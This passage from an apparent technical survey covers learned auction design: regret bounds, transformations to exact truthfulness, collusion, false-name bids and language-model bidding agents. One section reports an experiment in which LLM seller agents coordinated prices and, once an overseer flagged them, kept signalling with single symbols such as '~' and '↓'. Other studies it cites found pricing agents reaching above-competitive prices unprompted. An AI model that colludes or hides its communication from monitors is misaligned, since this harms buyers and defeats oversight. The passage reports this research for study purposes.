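The bound on regret is zero only if the auction finds the best option. An auction with 300 options can check them all, but BundleFlow uses 20,000 options for 150 items, and a programmer might save time by checking only the thousand that look most promising for the bid. The list of options checked then depends on the bid. If the option the auction returns is always within η of the best, regret is at most η. MIRT avoids the problem by shortening the list before it sees any bids, but a banner auction that generates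 new images for each set of bids still has a list that depends on them.

Softmax can cause regret if it stays in the code after training. Suppose a bidder can either buy an item priced at 0.50 or buy nothing, and the sharpness c is 10. A bidder who values the item at 0.60 wins with probability 0.73 if she bids truthfully, for an expected gain of 0.073. If she bids 1, she wins with probability 0.99 and her expected gain rises to 0.099. A bidder who values the item at 0.40 sometimes has to buy it at a loss. With K options, this regret is at most ln(K)/c. The bound is 0.003 for GemNet, which has 300 options and a final sharpness of 2,000. For BundleFlow, which has 5,000 options and a final sharpness of 0.2, the bound is 43, compared with revenues of about 390 to 650. Both designs switch to the exact maximum after training, so a tester should check that the deployed code does too.

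The auction also has to know what each option is worth to the bidder. One of the baselines in the BundleFlow experiments estimates this from random samples, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't exactly truthful unless its probabilities settle at 0 or 1. The problem is harder to avoid in *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026), where advertisers buy a stronger presence in a chatbot's answers and the platform provides it by amplifying neurons linked to their brands. The menu prices each level of amplification using only the other advertisers' bids, but the platform has to estimate the clicks each level will bring. Suppose an advertiser values a click at 1. The low level costs 0.05 and brings 0.10 clicks. The high level costs 0.12 and brings 0.15 clicks, but the platform estimates 0.20. An honest bid gets her the high level and a gain of 0.03,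 while a bid of 0.60 gets her the low level and a gain of 0.05.

Rounding creates no regret if it happens before the auction compares options. If the auction rounds payments to the nearest cent afterwards, each option's price can be off by half a cent, and regret can reach one cent. BundleFlow has to use the same rounded bundles and the same probabilities to choose an option and to deliver it, or the chosen option may not be the bidder's best. Its published formula for the probabilities multiplies each point's weight by a factor for how much the differential equation stretches the surrounding space. That factor applies to a spread-out density, whereas a single point keeps its weight when it moves.

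The code must also compute each bidder's menu without using her own bid. A layer that rescales inputs by the average of all bids would make the menu depend on that bid, even though the design on paper excludes it. A tester can change one bidder's bid and check that her menu stays identical to the last digit. Showing that this holds for every bid requires analyzing the code, so this property is a natural target for a machine-checked proof.

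## What a low regret figure does not say

When a bidder misreports, the seller can lose many times what the bidder gains, even if the regret figure is exactly right.

### A gain of one cent

Suppose a buyer values an item at 1. If she reports "high", she buys it for 0.90. If she reports "low", she has an 11% chance of getting it for free. Her expected gain is 0.10 if she reports honestly and 0.11 if she misreports, so her regret is 0.01. If she misreports, the seller's revenue falls from 0.90 to 0.

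After payment, the item and the ticket leave her almost equally well off. Their prices differ by 0.90, but prices enter regret only through their effect on her. Because researchers compute revenue on honest reports, a paper on this auction would show a revenue of 0.90 and a regret of 0.01.

Some buyers would pay the 0.90 rather than take the ticket to gain one cent. *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility* (Balseiro, Besbes and Castro, 2021) models a buyer who accepts any option within ε of her best one and, if there are several, takes the one the seller likes most. *Welfare-Preserving ε-BIC to BIC Transformation with Negligible Revenue Loss* (Conitzer, Feng and colleagues, 2020) warns against assuming that bidders will stay honest because the gain from misreporting is small, since bidders who take part repeatedly may find a misreport that reliably benefits them. Curry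 and colleagues add that some people are better at finding such misreports than others. In Boston, some parents got better school places by misreporting their preferences while others reported honestly, and the city switched to a truthful system.

Low regret doesn't guarantee that bids will be close to values. In one of Curry and colleagues' networks for one bidder and two items, many of the best misreports were far from the bidder's true values, although the largest regret among them was only 0.014.

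### Repairing an auction with one buyer

Rahme and colleagues compare auctions using a score based on a price discount, an idea usually credited to Noam Nisan. The discount can also make an auction exactly truthful. If no buyer can gain more than ε by misreporting, a discount of √ε is enough. In the lottery example, ε is 0.01, so the discount is 10%. The item now costs 0.81 and the ticket is still free. The buyer gains 0.19 from buying the item and 0.11 from taking the ticket, so the buyer chooses the item and the seller collects 0.81.

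*The Sample Complexity of Up-to-ε Multi-Dimensional Revenue Maximization* (2018) gives a short proof. Take any option that cost over √ε less than the one the auction intended for the buyer. At the old prices, switching to it could gain her at most ε. Her intended option now has a larger discount, by more than √ε · √ε = ε, so switching no longer pays. She may still move to a slightly cheaper option, which is why the guarantee has two factors:

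new revenue ≥ (1 − √ε) · (old revenue − √ε)

For the lottery example this gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, below the 0.81 that the seller collects. The loss is of order √ε, so the seller has to cut regret to a quarter of its value to halve the loss.

### Repairing an auction with several bidders

A discount is not enough with several bidders, because their choices must be jointly feasible. The known transformations take an auction in which no type of bidder can gain more than ε by misreporting, on average over her rivals' values, and turn it into one that is exactly Bayesian incentive compatible (BIC).

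Conitzer and colleagues assume that each bidder's values are independent of the others' and come from a finite list of types. For each bidder, they draw a graph with an arrow from one type to another if the first would like the second's outcome at least as much as its own. The procedure then repeats two steps:

1. If the arrows form a cycle and some type on it strictly prefers the next type's outcome, give each type on the cycle the outcome and payment of the next.
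2. If no such cycle remains, find a type that still gains by misreporting and that no other type strictly envies. Lower its payment, together with the payments of the types whose arrows lead to it, until a new arrow appears or a gain reaches zero.

In the lottery example, the only arrow runs from the "high" type to the "low" type, so the procedure lowers the price from 0.90 to 0.89, and the seller loses one cent instead of 90.

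The transformed auction gives bidders at least as much total value as before, and revenue falls by at most ε times the total number of types across all bidders. This bound is weak when there are many types. With two bidders, two items and 100 possible values per item, each bidder has 10,000 types. With an ε of 0.001, the bound allows a revenue loss of 20, although revenue is only about 0.88. Conitzer and colleagues prove that, if total value must not fall, the worst-case loss grows with the number of types.

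The other approach has the auction misreport on the bidder's behalf. *An Efficient ε-BIC to BIC Transformation and Its Application to Black-Box Reduction* (Cai, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2019) builds on a method called *replica-surrogate matching*. For each bidder, the auction draws two lists of random types and adds her reported type to the first. It matches the two lists to maximize the total utility of the types in the first, charging for sought-after matches, and then treats the bidder as if she had reported the type matched to hers. She has no reason to lie, because an honest report already gets her the best available substitute.

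When bidders can opt out, the revenue loss is of order n√ε for n bidders, however many types there are. For two bidders and an ε of 0.001, that is about 0.06 before constants. The seller needs only samples of each bidder's values and the ability to run the original auction. When outcomes don't allow opting out, the loss is of order nmε, where m is the largest number of types per bidder, and the seller must know the full distributions. Cai and colleagues show that estimating the average utilities from samples, however many, can leave a small incentive to lie, so they use a randomised procedure that doesn't need the estimates.

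These transformations assume that ε caps the gain for every type, but papers on learned auctions report regret averaged over types. Conitzer and colleagues extend their result to average ex-post regret when types are independent and equally likely. When some types are rarer than others, they prove that no transformation can always keep both total value and nearly all the revenue, even with one buyer. An invented example shows how this can happen. Each buyer wants one item, and the middle columns list what the items are worth to her.

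| Type | Share of buyers | Lamp | Chair | Rug | Outcome when honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.8% | 1.01 | 1 | 0 | Lamp for 1 |
| B | 0.1% | 0 | 1.01 | 1 | Chair for 1 |
| C | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | Rug for free |

Type B could claim the free rug and gain 0.99, but she is so rare that average regret is only 0.001. Revenue is 0.999. If the seller wants a truthful auction that still gives everyone her favourite item, the rug can cost at most 0.01, or type C would refuse it. The chair can then cost at most 0.02, or type B would take the rug, and the lamp at most 0.03, or type A would take the chair. Revenue falls below 0.03. The seller could avoid this loss by withdrawing the rug, which lowers total value by 0.00001, so the impossibility matters much less to a seller who cares only about revenue.

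The transformed auction is also truthful only in the Bayesian sense, so a bidder who can predict her rivals' bids may still gain by misreporting. Conitzer and colleagues show that some approximately Bayesian-truthful auctions earn far more than any dominant-strategy auction can, so no general method can make such auctions dominant-strategy truthful while preserving their revenue. They leave open whether such a method exists for auctions with low expected ex-post regret and several bidders. Their transformation also requires private values. If one bidder's value depends on another's information, an auction with a small ε can earn far more than any exactly Bayesian-truthful auction.

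### Revenue above the known optimum

Revenue above the truthful optimum is a warning sign. Curry and colleagues' 1 × 2 network earned 0.593, against an optimum of 0.55. With 3,000 test profiles, the standard error is about 0.007, so sampling error doesn't explain the excess.

For one bidder, the excess also gives a minimum for the regret without any search. By the formula behind the score of Rahme and colleagues, an auction with revenue P and average regret r can become a truthful one that earns (√P − √r)². That can't exceed the optimum P\*, so

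r ≥ (√P − √P\*)²

Here the minimum is about 0.0008, whereas the solver found an average regret of 0.019, more than 20 times as much.

Balseiro and colleagues worked out how much extra revenue a given slack can buy when a seller offers one item to one buyer. The answer depends on how quickly revenue drops as the price moves away from the best one. If the drop is proportional to the distance raised to the power α, the extra revenue is at most of order

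ε^(α/(2α − 1))

For uniform values between 0 and 1, a price p earns p(1 − p), which falls short of its peak by (p − 0.5)². So α is 2, and a slack of ε can add revenue of order ε^(2/3). Ignoring constants, a slack of 0.001 can add about 0.01, ten times as much. The seller needs lotteries to reach this rate, because without them the gain is only of order ε.

Learned auctions are often reported to earn slightly more than the known optimum. *Data Market Design through Deep Learning* (2023) trains RegretNet to sell information to several buyers. In all seven settings with a known optimum, the network earned more than the optimum, for example 0.64 against 0.632, with measured regret below 0.001. The excess is within the reported margin of error in three of them, but chance would rarely put all seven above the optimum. A regret of 0.001 is enough to account for excesses of this size. The paper describes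 its regret values as diagnostics, not certified upper bounds.

### Bidders who act together

Ex-post regret measures how much one bidder could gain by changing one bid, under one name, in one auction, assuming that she wants to maximize her value minus her payment. If any of these conditions fails, a deviation can be profitable even when regret is exactly zero. The problems in the rest of this section therefore also affect auctions that are truthful by construction.

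Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction value an item at 0.80 and 0.50. If the second agrees to bid 0, the first pays nothing instead of 0.50 and can share the gain. Neither could have gained by misreporting alone, so regret is zero. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1 and the lower-value bidder always bids 0, expected revenue falls from 0.333 to 0. With a reserve price of 0.5, it falls only from 0.417 to 0.375, because the winner still pays the reserve.

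The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price rule to many items. It picks the allocation with the highest total value and charges each winner the loss that her presence causes the others. *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) proves that colluding in a VCG auction never wins the colluders more items and never raises revenue or total value. When bidders' values are independent and follow the same distribution, the damage is substantial only if the coalition is large. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) points out that no mechanism can stop all the suppliers in an auction from raising their prices together.

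A tester could extend the regret search to pairs of bidders by looking for the two bids that maximise their combined utility. The search would have twice as many variables and would still give only a lower bound on the pair's regret. In most auctions it would find a profitable joint misreport, since a pair can gain by colluding wherever one bidder's bid helps set the other's price.

### Collusion among language-model agents

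Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents would collude. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, simulated a metal market with five buyers and five sellers, all language models. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could post a price for one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and priced each trade at the midpoint between them. A lot cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers, so the competitive price was $90. Each agent had a memory and a private scratchpad for planning, and was told to maximise its company's profit.

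In the basic version, sellers could send each other one message per round. Agrawal and colleagues compared ten sessions with messages to ten without. In other sessions, they added an overseer that watched the messages for collusion, a note from the chief executive threatening to decommission agents with poor profit margins, or both. All the sellers in the table below ran on GPT-4.1, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

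| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18–89.69) | $613 (385–919) |
| Messages | $90.52 (88.06–92.87) | $451 (381–521) |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 (85.15–87.30) | $365 (258–481) |
| Messages and pressure for profit | $96.26 (95.84–96.60) | $378 (200–593) |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 (95.65–96.55) | $450 (326–579) |

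The sellers clearly tried to coordinate. When they could message each other, their asking prices were higher and moved closer together over time, and another model that read their private plans rated them as more collusive. When the overseer caught them, they were limited to five characters per message, but some kept signalling with single symbols, such as "~" for holding prices and "↓" for lowering them.

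The evidence that the sellers gained from coordinating is weak. The price ranges with and without messages overlap, and the average with messages is barely above the competitive price. Profit was lower with messages because buyers, who were also language models, often refused to trade. If the profit figures cover all five sellers, they imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150. Pressure from the chief executive raised prices by about $6, but Agrawal and colleagues note that each seller may have become more reluctant to cut its price, without any collusion.

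Prices also varied with the model. In a separate comparison, the average price was $91.44 when all the sellers were GPT-4.1, $88.63 when all were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $89.37 in mixed groups. Both models date from early 2025. Because a seller in this market can gain by asking for more than her cost, it was not a truthful auction, and the experiment is evidence about what such agents attempt but doesn't test how a truthful auction would hold up.

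Language models can also reach high prices without exchanging messages. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts an experiment by Fish and colleagues in which pricing agents for competing firms quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to coordinate. Innocuous changes to the prompt affected how far prices rose. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) measured prices 22% above the benchmark for two copies of DeepSeek-R1 that gave weight to future profit, and 57% above it for a closed-source model. When the prompt told such agents not to collude, prices dropped to 29% below the benchmark. An instruction may not always be enough, because *Who Leads and Who Collects* also describes a study in which forbidding collusion in the prompt had no effect but an enforcement mechanism did.

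*Coalitional strategy-proofness* extends truthfulness to groups by requiring that no group can gain by misreporting together. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that it doesn't capture collusion that agents learn without any agreement. Even if a search over every group's joint misreports finds no profitable one, agents could still learn over many rounds to keep their bids low.

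### False names

Truthfulness also assumes that each bidder uses a single name, which online auctions can rarely enforce. Suppose a rival bids 5 for items A and B together and nothing for either alone, and you value the pair at 8. In a VCG auction, an honest bid wins both for 5. *Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* describes how you can pay less by opening two accounts and bidding 4 for A under one and 4 for B under the other. If either account were absent, the rival would win with its bid of 5, so each account pays 5 minus the other's bid of 4, or 1. You pay 2 in total.

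Suppliers can also gain by splitting an offer. In an energy-market example from *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods*, a supplier who offers the whole job for $500 when a rival asks $600 receives $600. Two suppliers who offer parts of the job for $100 and $400 receive $200 and $500, so splitting the first offer in two would bring in an extra $100.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* also shows that false names don't help in a VCG auction if the rivals' combined valuation is *submodular*, meaning that an extra item is never worth more to them when they already have more items. The rival in the example violates this condition, because A adds nothing on its own but 5 once she has B. Additive bidders satisfy it, but the theorem covers only VCG auctions, not learned ones. The proof that menu auctions are truthful doesn't rule out gains from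 false names either, because it assumes that a bidder can't influence her own menu. A bidder with a second account can, because her second bid is one of the rival bids that determine the menu.

Designers can train auctions to resist false-name bids. *Machine Learning Approaches to Automated Mechanism Design for Public Project Problem* (2022) reports that Sakurai and colleagues did this in 2019 by adding the gains from such bids to RegretNet's training loss. As with ordinary misreports, the training penalises only the bids that the search finds. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) reports that mechanisms that rule out false-name bidding entirely tend to deliver low total value, and shows that some false-name attacks leave the bidder who tries them worse off.

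### Bids that affect later auctions

A bid can change the terms of future auctions. Suppose a seller runs two second-price auctions for identical items, with a single bidder who values each at 0.80. The reserve is 0.50 in the first auction and 90% of her first bid in the second. If she bids 0.80 in the first, she earns 0.30, then faces a reserve of 0.72 and earns 0.08. If she bids 0.50, she still earns 0.30 in the first, but the second reserve is 0.45 and she earns 0.35. Each auction taken alone has zero regret, but misreporting in the first gains her 0.27 overall.

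Retraining a learned auction on past bids gives bidders an incentive to underbid, because low bids now can lower the reserve price later. Dütting and colleagues' method assumes that the training profiles are true values, but a seller's records contain bids. If every bidder halves her bids, values that are uniform between 0 and 1 look uniform between 0 and 0.5, and the best reserve appears to be 0.25 instead of 0.5. One bidder among thousands has little influence on the next version, but a large advertiser may have a lot.

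Sellers can also profit from repetition, within limits. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2017) studies repeated sales of one item to bidders who learn as they go. It uses an approximate-to-exact transformation to show that average revenue can exceed that of Myerson's auction only by an amount that shrinks with more rounds, provided no bidder would have gained much by bidding like another type.

### Budgets, return targets and bidding agents

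Regret is calculated as if a bidder maximises value minus payment, but many advertisers have other goals. One might want as much value as possible without spending more than that value in total. Suppose she enters two second-price auctions for adverts worth 1 each, where the rival bids are 0.40 and 1.50. If she bids honestly, she wins only the first. If she bids 1.60 in both, she wins both and pays 1.90 for a value of 2, which meets her target. The regret formula counts the second purchase as a loss of 0.50.

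A budget can make underbidding profitable. Suppose a bidder has 0.50 to spend across two auctions held one after the other. She values each item at 0.80, and the highest rival bids are 0.50 in the first auction and 0.10 in the second. If she bids honestly, she wins the first item, earns 0.30 and has nothing left for the second. If she skips the first item, she wins the second and earns 0.70. Both auctions use the second-price rule, so each has zero regret when measured separately.

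Advertisers with such goals usually hand the bidding to software, an *autobidder*, and tell it their values or targets. They may then gain by misreporting to it. Dube proves that the most they can gain this way equals the autobidder's *within-range regret*, the difference in expected utility between the bid that an honest report produces and the best bid that any report could produce.

Suppose an advertiser values an item at 0.80, the rival's bid is uniform between 0 and 1, and the autobidder bids whatever value she reports. Her incentives are the same as if she bid herself. Truthful reporting is best in a second-price auction, while in a first-price auction she gains 0.16 on average by reporting 0.40 instead. Dube notes that the result can reverse with a different agent. Kolumbus and Nisan found that with agents that learn to minimise their own regret, truthful reporting is best in the first-price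 auction but not in the second-price one. The incentive to misreport therefore depends on the agent as well as the auction, and a test of the auction alone can't measure it.

Limits on the agent can create such an incentive too. If the autobidder may bid at most 40% of the reported value in this first-price auction, an honest report leads to a bid of 0.32, when the best bid is 0.40. The advertiser can get the best bid by reporting 1.00, 1.25 times her true value. Dube tested language models from five providers as bidding agents under a similar cap. With every model, an honest report gained less than was possible, and an inflated report recovered the difference.

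## AI bidders as the searchers

A published regret figure comes from a search whose method and computing budget the researchers chose. A bidder who searches for herself, or has an AI agent do it, may know more or less about the auction than the researchers did, and may use far more or far less computation on each bid. She may also be able to reuse the result of one search many times.

### What the bidder can see

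If the seller publishes the network, a bidder can run any search on it that a researcher can, including a solver if the network is small. The seller is likely to publish it, because bidders have little reason to trust an auction whose rule they can't inspect, and a learned auction's rule is its weights.

The seller may instead let bidders try hypothetical bids and see the resulting allocation and payment. A bidder can then estimate gradients from these queries. With ten items, each gradient step takes eleven queries, one for her current bid and ten that each slightly raise the bid on one item. A search with 11 starts and 2,000 steps takes 242,000 queries for one auction. She can reduce this number by training a copy of the auction on the query results and searching the copy, as Ivanov and colleagues did to check RegretFormer.

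A low regret protects the seller well against a bidder who sees only her own past results, because she has to experiment with real bids and her profit varies between auctions for reasons unrelated to her misreport. If her profit has a standard deviation of 0.3, where an item is worth at most 1, and she misreports in half of her auctions, an average gain of g reaches twice its standard error after about 16 · (0.3/g)² auctions. That is about 560,000 auctions for a gain of 0.0016, the regret that You et al. found in RegretNet in the 3 × 10 setting, and eleven for a gain of 0.37, the regret they found in RegretFormer.

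The published figure is too high in one respect, because it assumes that the bidder knows her rivals' bids. In a sealed-bid auction she doesn't, even if she has the weights. In the earlier first-price auction with uniform values, knowing the rivals' bids doubled the gain of a bidder with value 0.80, from 0.16 to 0.32.

A bidder who doesn't know her rivals' bids can still search for the bid that does best on average, which gives her the ex-interim gain. An advertiser who bids against the same rivals thousands of times a day can predict their bids fairly well, so her gain lies between the ex-interim and ex-post gains. A weak search makes the published regret too low, and assuming that bidders know their rivals' bids makes it too high. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

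### When a search pays for itself

Let V be the highest possible value of an item in dollars, g the average gain from searching as a fraction of V, and c the cost of one search. Searching before every auction pays when

V · g > c

The running times from You and colleagues give a rough estimate of c for ALGnet in the 5 × 10 setting. Their test runs 50,000 searches, one for each of the five bidders in 10,000 profiles. The table assumes that the computer costs $2 an hour.

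| Search | Hours for the whole test | Cost of one search | Regret found | V at which a search breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided search | 1.19 | $0.00005 | 0.0052 | about $0.01 |
| 1,000 starts, 2,000 steps | 216.9 | $0.009 | 0.0052 | about $1.70 |

A display advert usually sells for less than a cent, so even the guided search would cost more than the bidder gains from it. The search would be profitable for almost anything more expensive. These thresholds use ex-post regret as the gain, which assumes the bidder knows her rivals' bids. If she has to guess them, the item must be somewhat more valuable to justify the search.

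One rule for misreporting can also serve many auctions. ALGnet's misreporter is a rule of this kind, since it turns values into bids in a single pass, and a bidder could train a version that takes only her own values as input. If building the rule costs F and using it costs almost nothing, it pays after N auctions when

N · V · g > F

With F at $500, V at half a cent and g at 0.002, N is 50 million auctions. A large advertiser could enter that many within days, although she would gain an average of a thousandth of a cent from each. A seller can make such a rule unprofitable by retraining the network often enough, because the bidder has to build a new rule after each retraining.

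Cheaper computing lowers c and F, and the break-even points fall in proportion. Language models can also lower F by writing and debugging a search program that would otherwise take a researcher's time. An agent can do its compute-intensive reasoning once, while writing the program, and then let the program bid.

### Truthful as far as a bidder knows

A bidder who can't find a profitable misreport has no reason to misreport. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) bases a formal guarantee on this observation.

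The VCG auction is truthful only if it finds the allocation with the highest total value. With bids on bundles, that problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly, and a seller has to use an approximate one. Under VCG payments, a bidder's utility equals the total value of the outcome, counting her own true values and the others' declared ones, plus a term she can't affect. She therefore gains from a lie exactly when it leads the algorithm to an outcome with a higher total.

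Profitable lies nearly always exist when an auction uses VCG payments without finding the optimal allocation. Nisan and Ronen prove that no reasonable algorithm combined with VCG payments is truthful unless it finds the true optimum, where "reasonable" means that it gives an item to any bidder who is the only one to want it. They extend their results to affine maximisers. An auction can avoid the problem by optimising perfectly over a restricted set of outcomes, as a learned affine maximiser with a short list of candidates does.

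Their other remedy is the *second-chance mechanism*. Each bidder submits her values together with an *appeal function*, which takes the list of all bids and returns a different list that she expects the algorithm to handle better. The mechanism runs the algorithm on the original bids and on every bidder's appeal, then keeps the outcome with the highest total value according to the original bids.

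Suppose Alice values an item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million, and a poor algorithm always picks the second-highest bidder. If everyone is honest, Bob wins. Alice could win by falsely bidding $1.5 million. In the second-chance mechanism, she bids $2 million and submits an appeal asking the algorithm to try $1.5 million instead. The appeal produces an outcome worth $2 million rather than $1.7 million, so she gets the item without lying. If the appeal had produced a worse outcome, the mechanism would have ignored it.

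The guarantee is that honesty is *feasibly dominant*. Let kᵢ be bidder i's knowledge, a function that gives the best reply she is aware of to some of the things the others might do. An action aᵢ is feasibly dominant if

uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(kᵢ(a₋ᵢ), a₋ᵢ)

for every a₋ᵢ to which she knows a reply. An ordinary dominant action has to be at least as good as every possible reply, known or not. The result requires some assumptions, chiefly that she knows of no lie that works by changing what her rivals' appeals do.

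A learned auction that passes a regret search has a similar kind of guarantee, but it depends on the tester's search instead of the bidder's knowledge, and the bidder may know more than the tester. In the second-chance mechanism, a bidder who finds a better lie submits it as an appeal, which raises the total value. In an auction trained for revenue, her gain isn't tied to the total value, so it usually comes out of the seller's revenue.

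A seller with a single buyer could run the search on the buyer's behalf. The auction takes her reported values, searches for her best misreport and gives her the outcome that misreport would have produced. If the search always finds a misreport whose utility is within η of the best, she can gain at most η by lying. The seller earns less, but the revenue figure no longer depends on the buyer being bad at searching. With several bidders this is much harder, because each bidder's best misreport depends on the misreports the auction picks for the others.

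Other designs do not aim for honest reports. Under the *revelation principle*, a seller can achieve with a truthful design anything she can achieve with strategic bidders. Conitzer and Sandholm (2004) argue in *Computational criticisms of the revelation principle* that this fails when computing is limited. In the cases they study, running the best truthful mechanism means solving an NP-complete problem. An *insincere* mechanism can leave that problem to one of the agents, who has to solve it to find her best report. The designer does as well as under the best truthful mechanism if the agent succeeds, and better if she fails.

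The relative computing power of the mechanism and the agents also matters. According to *Mechanism design for software agents with complete information*, the revelation principle holds when both are limited to polynomial time, roughly the computations that stay practical as problems grow. It fails when only the mechanism is limited, because a truthful version of the mechanism would have to do the agents' computing for them.

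Easier search for misreports does little harm to a mechanism of the kind Conitzer and Sandholm describe. The designer loses the extra benefit from agents who fail to find their best misreport, but still does as well as with the best truthful mechanism. A design that relies on agents staying honest because profitable lies are hard to find loses its guarantee. Nisan and Ronen doubted such designs because a proof of hardness typically covers only the worst cases, and manipulation may be easy in ordinary ones. A learned auction with positive regret has the same weakness, because researchers calculate its revenue on honest bids.

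### Telling one's own agent the truth

Many bidders won't search but will tell an agent what they want. The most such a bidder can gain by misleading her own agent is the within-range regret that Dube defined in July 2026. Let π(t) be the bid the agent makes after the report t, and call a bid reachable if some report leads to it. For a bidder with true value θ, the within-range regret is

W(θ) = [max over reachable bids m of U(m | θ)] − U(π(θ) | θ)

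where U is her expected utility against the other agents. W equals the gain from misreporting because choosing a report amounts to choosing a reachable bid.

Within-range regret (W) is never more than the agent's ordinary regret, which compares its bid with every possible bid. In 60,000 random games, W averaged 1.17 and ordinary regret 1.64. A low W doesn't show that the agent bids well. An agent that makes the same bid whatever its client says is useless, but its W is zero because no report changes the bid.

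Platforms often restrict what agents may do, for instance by limiting their bids. Dube proves that if a restriction stops the honest report from leading to the best bid but leaves that bid reachable through another report, honest reporting is no longer optimal, because the other report is better.

Dube tested 25 language models under a cap on bids. Each model bid for a client in a first-price auction against a rival whose bid was uniform between 0 and 300, with instructions to maximise the client's expected profit. The models didn't know that software then reduced any bid above 40 to 40 plus 40% of the excess. For a client who valued the item at 200, the best bid without this reduction would be 100. A model that bid 100 had an actual bid of 64 and an expected profit of 29.0. If the client claimed a value of 375, the actual bid was 99.2 and the expected profit 33.3.

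Seventeen models bid exactly as theory prescribes, so they had the same within-range regret, 5.79 on average over five client values. The best report averaged 1.76 times the true value. Five models also bid under a second-price rule, which gives no reason to misreport without the cap. With the cap, the best report averaged 1.54 times the true value. The incentive to misreport disappears if the agent itself picks the best bid it is allowed to make, instead of software altering its choice afterwards.

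Exact computation of within-range regret is #P-hard when the range of possible reports is very large, as it is for prompts to a language model, so Dube estimates it from samples. To keep a weak search from distorting the estimate, Dube proposes scoring each sample with either an exact solver or a search from many starting points, then adding a statistical allowance. Dube describes both the scoring and the allowance as erring on the high side. That is true of the exact solver, but a search from many starting points can still miss the best misreport and score the sample too low.

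The estimate also stops being valid when the agent changes. If an update moves no agent's bid by more than Δ, the possible gain from misreporting rises by at most 2LnΔ, where n is the number of agents and L is how fast utility changes with the bids. With three agents, L = 1 and Δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.06, more than ten times the regret that most papers on learned auctions report.

### Language models in textbook auctions

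Experiments can test whether AI agents take advantage of an incentive to misreport. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, compared five language models with people in seven kinds of auction. Groups of three copies of a model bid once, with instructions to maximise expected profit. Shah and colleagues reconstructed the human bids from summary statistics in published laboratory studies. The table shows the average distance between the actual bid and the bid theory recommends, as a percentage of the average recommended bid. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same unknown amount to everyone, and each bidder has a noisy estimate of it.

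| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.7 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

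The models' mistakes differ in direction from people's. In second-price auctions with private values, when people deviate from bidding their true value, they bid too much in about 92% of cases. When GPT-4o deviated by more than 2%, it bid too little in 81% of cases.

GPT-5-mini is the most relevant model here because it is the only one of the five that reasons at length before it answers. Under the second-price rule, it bid its value almost exactly. Under the first-price rule with three bidders, it bid almost exactly the recommended two-thirds of its value. It therefore misreported only when doing so was profitable. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so current models probably bid at least as well.

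A truthful rule doesn't guarantee truthful bids from every model. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 trials of a truthful auction with each of two models. One bid its exact value every time. The other usually bid close to its value but matched it exactly in only one trial.

Presentation accounts for some of these errors. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, a study from September, gave four models values between $0 and $49 and compared a sealed-bid second-price auction with an ascending clock, where the price rises and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. The two formats have the same allocation and payment rule. The average bid was below the bidder's value by the following amounts:

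| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $0.50 | $0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $1.60 | $1.20 |
| GPT-4o | $3.30 | $0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | $5.30 | $0.30 |

In the sealed-bid auction, the models most often planned to bid just below their value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only under a first-price rule. A short note that the bid decides whether you win, not what you pay, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Describing what happens after a winning and a losing bid cut it to $1.29. Asking the models to think about their opponents' likely bids raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models already bid close to truthfully, so better presentation can improve their bids only slightly.

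In all of these experiments, the model read an auction rule a few sentences long, usually one that could have appeared in its training data. A learned auction's rule consists of many thousands of weights, which no agent can recognise or reason through. A bidding agent can either trust the seller's claim that truthful bidding is its best strategy or search for profitable misreports.

### Exploiting matching rules

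Agents exploit a rule that is easy to understand. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play five applicants who submitted rankings of five schools, employers or nurseries. They ran 100 trials for each combination of rules, preferences and setting. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made misreporting as easy as possible.

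Two of the rules can reward a misreport. The Boston mechanism, once used in that city's schools, first fills places permanently with the students who rank a school first, so a student rejected by her first choice may find her second choice full. *Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance* (EADA) first runs deferred acceptance, in which schools hold applicants provisionally until nobody has an application left to make. It then removes applications that were held for a while and blocked someone else before being rejected, and runs the procedure again.

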